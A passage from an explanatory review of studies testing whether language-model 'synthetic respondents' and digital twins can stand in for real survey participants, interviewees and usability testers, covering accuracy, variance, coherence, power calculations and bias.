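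Ratto found that the models' group-specific answers were less accurate than an even simpler baseline, which gives every group the whole survey's average answer. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another support a policy, and the overall figure is 50%. Using 50% for both groups gives an error of 5 points each. A model that guesses 35% and 65% correctly identifies which group is more supportive, but its error is 10 points for each. A simulated breakdown by group could therefore make someone's picture of the groups less accurate if they already know the national figure.

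In the July benchmark, models matched human answers more closely when they estimated the probability of each answer for a given profile instead of picking one answer. On the American questions, this cut the distance between simulated and human answers from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The models evidently contain better information about the spread of opinion than their simulated individuals express. But the smaller models sometimes failed to return usable probabilities, and Llama 3.1 8B failed 85% of the time on the international questions.

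### How answers go together

Researchers often want to know which traits are associated with an opinion, as well as how common the opinion is. They usually use regression, which estimates how much an answer changes with one trait while the others stay the same. For example, a regression can estimate how much more warmly older people feel towards conservatives than younger people of the same party, income and education. The estimate for each trait is called a coefficient.

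Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the real and simulated thermometer ratings. Of the coefficients from GPT-3.5's answers, 48% differed significantly from the real ones. Of these, 32% had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. A researcher relying on the simulated answers could have reported, for example, that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder.

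GPT-3.5 reproduced the effects of ideology best and those of party fairly well, though it made party's effects too strong. It did much worse with the other traits. When Bisbee and colleagues removed the political traits from the personas, errors grew sharply for politically charged groups such as the parties and gay people. Personas with only the political traits were about as accurate as the full ones.

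Opinions are also related to one another independently of any one trait. Political scientists call the strength of these relationships constraint. When it is high, someone's view on gun control helps to predict their view on abortion. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. They measured constraint partly as the share of variation in all the answers that a single underlying dimension could explain, and concluded that the models distorted the structure of people's opinions. Percentages for each question cannot reveal this error, because 50% of a sample can support each of two policies whether the supporters are the same people or completely different ones.

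*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic detail in a persona at a time and recorded whether the answer changed. The models' answers changed with every detail, including where the human data showed no such effect. The study also found that the answers were too coherent and too limited in range. It warns that these problems could become harder to detect if people publish synthetic answers as real survey data, because later models may learn from those answers and the human data used for comparison would include them.

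### Repeating the same test

If a pollster repeats a survey a month later, the results should be similar unless opinion has changed. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were slightly less extreme than the April ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 at the end of June, and the July ratings moved noticeably towards the middle, with the lowest ratings rising most. The researchers suggested that new training might have stopped the model from expressing the strongest dislike, but only OpenAI could check. A company tracking its reputation with a synthetic sample could mistake an update like this for a change in public opinion.

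Details of the prompt can also change the answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversing the order of the options changed 9.8% of Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8% of Haiku 4.5's on the American questions. Running the same prompt twice changed only 1.1% and 2.6%, respectively. The order of options affects people too, so pollsters often vary it, and researchers who use synthetic samples should do the same.

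More recent models may be more stable, but that does not make them more accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three successive weeks. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples through Prolific. The synthetic samples became surprisingly consistent with each other, but not equally consistent with the human samples. Prolific participants are volunteers, so the comparison does not show how far the models were from the general population, but it does show that getting the same synthetic result three times is no reason to trust it.

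### Why models can predict experiments

In contrast to these failures, one of the field's strongest successes is a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, that used a language model to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. In such an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages or descriptions and compare their answers to a question that follows. The first version of the study, from 2024, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers to the same materials. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.85. It was also high for experiments that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so memory of published results can't be the whole explanation.

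This is compatible with the survey results because an experiment's effect is the difference between two averages. Suppose people rate a policy 4.0 out of 7 on average after a plain message and 4.3 after a persuasive one, while the model's simulated respondents rate it 5.0 and 5.3. The simulated ratings are one point too high in both conditions, so the error cancels out and the model predicts the effect of 0.3 exactly. An ordinary survey has no second condition to subtract, so the whole error remains.

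The correlation would also stay at 0.85 if the model doubled every predicted effect, just as the correlations for simulated chat replies did not depend on the replies' overall length. Doubled predictions would be fine for choosing the best message, but would mislead anyone deciding whether any message is worth the cost of a campaign.

As with the kettle ratings, a simulation can get the average right while its answers vary too little. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a study in which Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about future inflation. The models' average forecast was within a percentage point of the average in surveys. But between 44% and 70% of the human respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, and essentially none of the simulated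 respondents did. An economist could have used the simulation to estimate average expectations, but not to study households that expect very high inflation.

A model that predicts the results of known kinds of experiment well may do worse on new material. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected ratings from people and models. The rewording made the models' ratings significantly less similar to people's, by an amount that varied between models. Schröder and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a model against people for each experiment. These checks remove much of the saving from using models, though a small human check is still cheaper than a full study.

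### Planning a study with too narrow a spread

Some researchers use a synthetic sample only as a pilot, to decide how many real people to recruit. That number depends on the spread of the answers, which synthetic samples often get wrong, so this use can be risky even though real people still provide the final answer.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To compare the averages of two groups with 80% power, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher needs about

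n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

people in each group. Here s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because s is squared, halving it reduces n to a quarter.

In the persuasive message example, the real effect is 0.3. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the formula gives 251 people per group. If the synthetic pilot predicts the effect correctly but shows a standard deviation of only 0.6, about half the real value, as several studies of synthetic samples have found, the formula gives 63 people per group, and the researcher recruits that many.

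With 63 real people per group, whose ratings still have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/63), or about 0.21. The real effect is only 1.4 standard errors, and a significant result requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.42. The chance of getting one is about 29%. The study will probably miss the effect, and the researcher may drop a message that works. If the study gets a significant result in the right direction, its estimate will be at least 0.42, which is 40% above the real effect.

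A simulated pilot that exaggerates the effect as well as understating the spread of answers will underestimate the required sample even more. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to show that Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. In the real data, the gap between ratings of the two parties had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In GPT-3.5's answers, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. For 99% power, the study would need about 300 people based on the real figures but only 33 based on the simulated ones. The narrower spread alone cut the calculated number to roughly a quarter, and the exaggerated increase cut it by a further 60%.

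## Tests that match each synthetic respondent to one real person

A synthetic sample can have a realistic spread of answers and still be wrong, because the answers may vary for different reasons than people's do. Researchers can check this by building each synthetic respondent from one real person's traits, asking both the same questions, and comparing the answers pair by pair. Each pair shares the same age, job and country, so differences in those traits can't explain a gap between their answers.

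### What an average hides

An answer can be split into a part that the person's traits predict and a part that belongs to the individual:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + uᵢ

Here yᵢ is person i's answer, xᵢ is their traits, f(xᵢ) is the average answer of everyone with those traits, and uᵢ is person i's answer minus that average. Suppose school-bus drivers like Denise rate their worry about climate change at 2 out of 4 on average, but one of them answers 4 because a flood ruined her brother's house. Her predictable part is 2 and her individual part is 2. The individual parts average zero across everyone with the same traits, so a simulation could leave them out and still get every group average right.

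A digital twin needs both parts, because it has to answer as its own person would. A synthetic sample needs individual parts that vary as much as people's, but they don't have to belong to the right people. Suppose a perfect sampler gives each persona the answer of a random real person with the same traits. Its answer and the matched person's share only f(xᵢ), so their correlation equals the share of human variance that the traits explain. That share was 0.192 in the European data from earlier, so even this sampler would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the matched people. A model that always gave the exact average for the profile would have a higher correlation, √0.192 or about 0.44, but it would be a worse sample. A low correlation therefore counts heavily against a digital twin, but not necessarily against a synthetic sample.

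### 14,000 Europeans and their synthetic counterparts

The European data come from *Answering the persona, not the person*, which used 500 European Social Survey participants from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one participant: country, nine details such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The researchers copied these from the participant's own answers instead of having a model write a description, which might have made the person seem more consistent. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both models from 2025, answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration, climate, religion and life satisfaction. The models received each question in a separate request, with no record of their other answers.

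The researchers then used regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts, and tested the predictions only on people whose data were not used to fit the regression. The first three rows of the table are in units of the variance of the human answers.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
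| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Persona's share of the source's own variance | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.279 | 0.259 |

Each model's total variance, as a share of the human variance, can be estimated from the other figures. It is about 0.89 for Gemini (0.617 / 0.695) and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini (0.468 / 0.731). The paper's own totals are slightly lower because it compares the variances question by question before averaging. By either calculation, Gemini's answers have nearly nine-tenths of the human variance, so they would nearly pass a check on spread alone. But the persona accounts for about 70% of that variance, compared with 19% for people. GPT-5-mini would fail the same check because its answers vary too little.

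Over-determination was greatest on the question of whether children should learn obedience above all. In both models, the persona alone produced about 1.2 times as much variance as the human answers had in total, but it explained only 0.23 of the variance in the human answers.

Noise in people's survey answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini. Someone may misread a question or tick the wrong box, and no list of traits could predict that. But the researchers calculated that for noise to explain the whole gap, it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation between people on a typical question, far more than survey researchers usually assume.

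The models' answers correlate with those of the matched people at 0.279 and 0.259. Both are above the 0.19 of a perfect sampler, because the models leave out most of the individual variation. The regression reached 0.436 with the same 31 facts, though it also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, which the models did not see. Still, the gap shows that the models also misjudge the predictable part of people's answers. The models' answers follow the persona closely, but not in the way real people's answers follow from their traits.

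On the question about personal responsibility for climate change, for example, the participant's rating of caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% in Gemini's, but only 25% in people's. Country accounted for the largest share in people's answers, at 32%. The models gave too much weight to the trait most closely related to the question, while people's answers also depended on circumstances with no obvious link to it.

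The synthetic respondents also gave more civic-minded answers than the people they were matched to. One in five people said they were not at all interested in politics, but only one in a thousand synthetic respondents did. GPT-5-mini chose "Quite interested" for 88.6% of its personas and Gemini did so for 79.7%, while 33.2% of people chose it. On average, both models' respondents were more worried about climate change, more confident about taking part in politics and more inclined to think people helpful. Matching rules out the explanation that the synthetic sample contained more politically engaged kinds of people, though this kind of idealisation can be detected without it.

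### Fewer independent opinions

Excess coherence shows up when the 15 answers are considered together. The researchers measured how many separate patterns the answers contain with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the questions and measures how much of the variation lies along one independent pattern. For two questions with correlation r, the ratio reduces to 2/(1 + r²), which is 2 if the questions are uncorrelated and 1 if they always move together. For 15 questions, it ranges from 1 to 15.

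It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Working backwards from these figures, a typical correlation between two questions was about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A synthetic respondent's view on immigration therefore predicts its view on climate change much better than it would for a person. The models had no record of their earlier answers, so the higher correlations can't come from matching new answers to earlier ones. More likely, the models based their answers to many different questions on the same few personal values.

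### Asking again and removing traits

Asking each synthetic respondent several times restores only about 12% of the individual part of people's answers, as noted earlier. This figure comes from a test of GPT-5-mini with 1,000 personas and three separate runs. The variance between runs was 0.098 of the human variance, compared with 0.808 for the individual part, and two runs gave the same answer 70.5% of the time.

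Even that 12% is random variation between runs, not really individuality. The bus driver whose brother lost his house will probably also give unusual answers about flood insurance, and she will still be worried next month. Random variation doesn't connect one answer to another or persist over time. Adding more of it might make the spread of answers look right, but it would not create people with consistent reasons for disagreeing with others like them.

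The researchers also removed the three traits that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. In one version they deleted the lines from the persona, and in another they replaced the values with "not recorded" to check whether a shorter prompt mattered. The variance explained by the persona roughly halved in both, from 0.427 to 0.230 with the lines deleted and 0.219 with the values hidden. However, the 28 remaining traits explained more variance than they had with the full persona (0.230 against 0.184), so the model relied on them more. In an earlier run that removed only the most influential trait, the next trait on the list became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions.

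GPT-5-mini's answers became more uniform when the personas contained fewer traits, whereas a person who knew less about somebody would probably be less sure what they thought. The share of personas receiving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, and nothing in the answers indicated that information was missing. The effect varied by question, and answers about immigration followed the remaining traits more strongly than they had followed the full persona.

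The study is limited by its prompts, which were all in English, always put the values last in the persona, and called the respondent a "consumer" even though most of the questions were political or social. Placing the values earlier might reduce their influence. Laurent Florès, one of the two authors, founded a company that offers synthetic samples, although the results do not favour digital twins.

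### Twins built from 500 answers

Thirty-one facts may be too few to capture an individual. Peng and colleagues gave their twins the answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 1,784 people between April and June 2025. They registered their 164 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the twins look best or worst. The topics included hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation, luxury goods and privacy.

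They measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between a twin's answer and its person's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people for each outcome. The table compares the full twins with simpler alternatives.

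| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Adding personal data raised the correlation, so it did help to rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance. The twins with no personal information have a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which changed both their answers and the model's.

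Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation:** the twins were closer to a model with no persona than to their own people, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Stereotyping:** they were closer still to twins that had only the 14 demographic facts.
- **Representation bias:** they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
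- **Ideological biases:** besides trusting other people more, they took a kinder view of technology. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and thought targeted advertising less intrusive.
- **Hyper-rationality:** besides their excess knowledge, they were more likely to choose the answer that careful reasoning would recommend.

Stereotyping resembles over-determination. Representation bias is harder to see without matching, because a sample's average error can be acceptable even when the errors fall mainly on poorer people.

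The main results come from GPT-4.1, and trying GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. Part of the difficulty is that even 500 of a person's answers are evidently little help in predicting how they will respond to an unfamiliar question. For 106 of the outcomes, the researchers trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data and up to 650 people's actual answers to the question. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29.

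### Why 85% and 0.2 can both be right

The best-known result on digital twins seems to contradict this. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* that their twins were 85% accurate. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. GPT-4o was then given each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

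The twins matched 68.85% of their people's answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. The division is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person can repeat them, but the result is easy to misread as the share of answers the twin got right. On the same scale, twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and random guessing would score about 0.33. The interviews therefore added 0.14 to the score achieved with those four facts alone.

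The two studies also used different measures. Accuracy depends mostly on how well a twin matches what people in general think, while the correlation that Peng and colleagues calculated depends only on how well the twins reflect differences between people. Suppose three people rate how much they like three things from 1 to 7, and a model gives all three twins the same set of answers.

| | Holidays | Rainy days | Tax rises |
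|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cara | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Every twin | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between person and twin along each row is above 0.9 for all three people, and the accuracy, as Peng and colleagues define it, is 0.93. But the twins' answers do not vary at all down each column, so they cannot show that Ben likes rain more than Cara does. Peng and colleagues count this lack of variation as a correlation of 0. They note that Park and colleagues calculated correlations along the rows, and that researchers more often want the correlations down the columns, for instance to find out who will buy a product.

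In an earlier study using Peng and colleagues' data set, twins built from the same 500 answers were 72% accurate on held-out questions, or 88% relative to people's own consistency in answering. That is slightly higher than the interview twins' 85%, but the same kind of twin had an average correlation of about 0.2 in the 19 new studies. The new questions were also less familiar, and some were unlike anything in the personal data.

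A revised version of the interview study, from late 2026, gave partly different results. Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. Twins with the interview alone matched 69.4% of answers. In a test on 200 participants, twins with both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched their own person 73% of the time and a model with no information about that person 64% of the time. Twins with only demographic facts matched their own person 61% of the time and the model with no information 75% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

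So with enough relevant information, a recent model can give answers closer to the individual than to its own default. The faults also shrank without disappearing:

| | Twins with demographic facts | Twins with interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
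| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The relevance of the information seems to matter a great deal. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. In games where participants divided real money, the extra information did not help. The twins' choices were no closer to people's than if every twin had made the average choice, and their excess rationality did not shrink. Three of the researchers co-founded the start-up Simile, though they collected the data before it existed.

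### Real people whom no synthetic respondent resembles

A synthetic sample should include somebody similar to each participant, though not necessarily an exact match. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* measures this with the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person as a list of answers to 100 questions. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for complete disagreement.

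For each real person, the researchers measure the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent, and then take the 95th percentile of these distances. They divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances to the nearest other real person. For example, if 95% of people have a synthetic respondent within 0.26 of them and another real person within 0.20, the gap is 0.26/0.20, or 1.3. A second sample of real people would score about 1.

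In October 2026, the researchers tested six models on American participants in the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They compared the models with two simple statistical methods. One draws the answer to each question separately, in the same proportions as the real participants' answers. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related. Both methods are fitted to the real answers, so they can serve as reference points but can't replace a survey.

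| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 |

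Measured in the other direction, from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real person, distances can be too small or too large. On the World Values Survey, Llama's respondents were unusually close to real people, with a ratio of 0.72, because they clustered around typical combinations of answers and left unusual people without a match. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano's respondents had a ratio of 1.17, which means that some of them combined answers in ways that real people rarely do.

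Checks on individual questions miss both problems. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the real percentages for every question as closely as possible, the gap fell to 1.13–1.15 on the World Values Survey and 1.18–1.23 on the election survey, still worse than the copula. The method that draws each answer separately scored 0.994 on an existing measure of how questions are related, almost the same as the 0.995 between two halves of the real sample. That measure compares groups, so it can't detect whether one person's answers belong together.

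Generating more respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real people in a group, the three open models tested at this size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.00 for drawing each answer separately. The larger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than separate draws on the election survey, but neither did as well as the copula on either survey.

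## Written answers, interviews and usability tests

A synthetic respondent has much more room for excess detail when it writes in its own words, talks to an interviewer or tries out a product than when it picks one of four options. The evidence on these open-ended uses ranges from a few researchers' impressions of a chatbot to experiments with thousands of people.

### Open-ended survey questions

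Survey designers would like to try out open-ended questions on a language model before paying people to answer them. Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*, tested whether that works. They used 1,024 answers from AmeriSpeak, the research organisation NORC's panel of Americans, about which problems the government should work on in the next year. Half the participants had seen a version that asked for an answer "in a few sentences", and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered that version too. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that they were taking a survey where the average answer was 10, 50 or 100 words long.

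The models tended to exceed these lengths, and their answers to the "few sentences" version also differed considerably in length from people's. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, people's answers were simpler on average but varied much more. The researchers measured variety of wording with the corrected type–token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by √(2 × the total number of words). A 12-word answer with 11 different words scores 11/√24, or about 2.2. The two models had similar scores, but their scores were not spread out in the same way as people's.

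The role given in the models' instructions also tended to affect their answers more than the question did, which is a serious weakness in a tool for comparing two wordings of a question. However, both models first appeared in 2023, and the researchers suggested that better prompts or other models might improve the results.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gives clearer figures. It studies survey participants who let a language model answer for them, and compares model-written and human-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data.

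| | Written by models | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 31 | 12 |
| Median number of themes per answer | 4 | 1 |
| Overlap in wording between answers | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Similarity in meaning between answers | 0.535 | 0.347 |

The overlap in wording is the number of words two answers share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Each model-written answer covered more than a person's, but the model-written answers were more like one another than people's were. Priorities also differed, with people asking for operators to delete their data in 29.6% of cases and models in 11.1%. A drone company that relied on the model-written answers would have underrated one of the public's main demands. The models were probably not playing a described person, so this is only indirect evidence about synthetic respondents with personas.

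*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that four GPT models consistently used a more varied vocabulary than human writers from different educational and language backgrounds. This helps to explain why simulated answers look better than they are. A single model-written answer can seem richer than a person's, even when a hundred of them contain less variety than a hundred human answers. Faults in written answers may also affect numerical results, because one method has models answer in free text and then converts the text into ratings.

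### Interviewing a model

In an interview, the researcher can ask follow-up questions, so a model has many chances to add detail. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers to redo an interview from one of their recent projects, with GPT-4-turbo as the participant. The projects covered subjects such as gig work, remote learning and assistive technology for older people. Each researcher wrote one or more personas, questioned the model for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared its answers with the transcript of a real interview.

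Across 179 questions, the model's answers averaged 356.5 words, which would take more than two minutes to say aloud. Much of this length came from the prompt template, which told the model to "give detailed, non-generic responses" and share anecdotes. The average therefore doesn't show how long the model's answers would have been by default.

The researchers were impressed at first. One of them, whom the paper calls Henri, recognised the complaints of care-home residents about having no control over their routines. Doubts set in after several questions. Another, Mario, said, "You can have detail without depth." The researchers described several things that their human participants had provided and the model had not:

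- **Particular events:** A ride-share driver had talked about his car breaking down on a Saturday evening. The model mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" without enough context for the researcher to analyse it.
- **Unflattering admissions:** An artist had said that his creative process starts with drugs. The researcher doubted that she could get a model to tell her that.
- **Contradiction:** Occupational therapists first said that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. By the fourth day, they admitted that they often do.
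- **Disagreement:** One researcher had assumed that drivers get too little information from their apps, and some drivers told her that they had all they needed. The model rarely challenged a question unless the researcher prompted it to.
- **Hesitation:** One gig worker clearly knew more about a subject than he was willing to say.

The therapists show how idealisation and excess coherence can combine. Their first answer was the official best practice, which is also the answer most likely to appear in a model's training data. A researcher who interviewed only the model would have got that answer on every day of the study, with no sign that actual practice was different.

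The personas also caused problems. One answer introduced the speaker as a 45-year-old sophomore who had experienced both in-person and remote learning, which few real students would do. Another researcher compared a low-income Latina student from Texas with a student whose background she did not specify, both newly admitted to an elite university. The model described the second student as having a supportive family and plenty of resources, and the first largely in terms of what her community lacked. The wording of the instructions also had a strong effect. When one researcher replaced "transparency concerns" with "experiences with information available on the app", the outlook in the model's answers changed.

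These are the impressions of 19 people, 16 of them academics, and most were sceptical beforehand. They knew which interview was artificial, and they tested one model from 2024. A stronger study would give independent readers unlabelled transcripts and have them count concrete events, contradictions and disagreements. Still, the researchers knew their subjects well, and several of their examples are specific enough to be some evidence even without a count. Many thought a model could help test interview questions, but Mario warned that it might push a project towards subjects real participants would not have raised.

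### When the real answer is surprising

Interviews and surveys are most valuable when they show that researchers' assumptions are wrong. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) tested whether models could reproduce such a result. In an earlier survey, 420 software developers in Silicon Valley answered 25 multiple-choice questions about ethics and politics at work. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked five AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to each answer the same questions 420 times.

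The synthetic developers had plausible ages, backgrounds and political views. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the synthetic ones. The real centrists were the least concerned about technology's effects on society, while the models presented moderates as the sensible middle. On the whole, the systems' answers were closer to each other than to people's answers, so a researcher who checked one system against another would have been falsely reassured.

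This is a clear case of idealisation, but the exact figures are less reliable. The paper gives about 30% for every system in one place, but says in another that their answers to ethical questions varied dramatically. It also contradicts itself on whether the models matched the developers' views about the influence of chief executives. The researchers dropped DeepSeek because it often repeated answers word for word.

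The method also encouraged typical answers. The researchers asked each system for a spreadsheet of answers, usually in batches of 30 to 50, instead of questioning 420 simulated individuals separately. They told ChatGPT to follow "likely patterns" instead of answering at random. Miklian and colleagues suggest using such data before a survey to record what people would expect it to find, so that new findings are easier to identify in the real results.

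### Finding the evidence on usability

In a usability test, researchers look for flaws in a design by recording where people hesitate, make mistakes or give up while trying to complete a task, such as buying a ticket. Companies have a strong reason to automate these tests, because one with five participants can cost $10,000 to $50,000, according to *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025).

Lewis and Sauro, in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, searched for peer-reviewed studies published since 2023 and found 12. They counted 9 encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones, but this tally is only a rough guide because it weights minor and major results equally. None of the 12 studies measured usability directly, and the only one on user research was the interview study by Kapania and colleagues.

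Much of the other evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Qualtrics, a survey company, reports that its synthetic data resembles human answers. The consulting firm EY used a system from the start-up Aaru to repeat a survey of 3,600 people in one day instead of six months, and reported that the results closely matched the original. A critic cited by Lewis and Sauro argues that the system had already learned from this kind of data. Lewis and Sauro found no peer-reviewed tests of Qualtrics's or Aaru's system.

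Many critics also have a stake in the outcome, because they sell research with real people. For example, *The State of Synthetic Users* quotes researchers who compare synthetic data to fake Amazon reviews, and its publisher, User Interviews, is in the user-research business. The best way to judge work from either side is by its methods.

### Where people click first

The largest controlled comparison is *What Would GPT Click* by Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), who all work for UXtweak, which runs a platform for testing designs on people. They used first-click tests, in which participants see a picture of a web page or app and click where they would start a task. The data came from 12 real tests by UXtweak's customers, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in areas such as healthcare, transport and entertainment.

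The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same pictures, instructions and questions. In the main version, the model predicted how many people in a described population would click each element. In another version, it answered as one participant at a time. The table uses averages to compare both versions with people.

| | People | GPT-4.1 as a population | GPT-4.1 as individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where clicks differed significantly from people's | – | 53% | 96% |
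| Different elements clicked per task | 9.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Spread of clicks, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Words per written answer | 13.3 | 9.1 | 33.7 |
| Variety of meaning among written answers | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The spread of clicks is their normalised entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k, where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of clicks that k elements receive. It is 0 when everyone clicks the same element, 0.47 when 90% of people click one element and 10% another, and 1 when the clicks are evenly divided. The simulated individuals scored 0.02, so nearly all of them clicked the same element despite their different ages, personalities and experience.

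In 71% of tasks, the element that GPT-4.1's simulated users clicked most was also the one people clicked most. That may be accurate enough to predict where most people will click, but usability tests are mainly useful for finding out where the others click. Real participants confused similar labels, clicked banners that looked like buttons, and tried the contact page when they could not find an answer. GPT-4.1 mostly did not reproduce these errors, and it sometimes clicked search boxes or social-media buttons that people had ignored.

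The newer GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, spread its clicks more widely (0.54), but they were no closer to people's overall, and its multiple-choice answers were further from people's. Detailed personas did not make the clicks more accurate than vague ones. Making the model less random made no difference either, and the researchers did not try making it more random.

Because the models could not reliably point to a position in a picture, Kuric and colleagues gave them a list of clickable elements that people did not get, with labels such as "Sign in menu item in the upper right". The list may have encouraged the models to match words in the task to words in the labels. The researchers also ran each version only once, after trial runs gave very similar results. These choices might affect the exact figures, but they are unlikely to explain why a whole group of personas clicked the same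 element.

### Ratings and invented complaints

After clicking, participants rated the designs and explained their choices. Both people and GPT-4.1 tended to be positive, but GPT-4.1's ratings followed almost the same pattern for every question, peaking at the highest or second-highest score. People's ratings were sometimes evenly spread, sometimes negative and sometimes nearly unanimous. A team using GPT-4.1 could therefore get similar satisfaction scores for a good design and a bad one.

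GPT-4.1's written answers were more than twice as long as people's when it played individuals. When it produced answers for a whole population at once, they were shorter than people's, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The short answers were not much more useful, since both kinds tended to be generic. People described what they had expected to find or what had confused them, and some wrote "meh" or "I gave up". The model's criticism was typically mild and came with praise.

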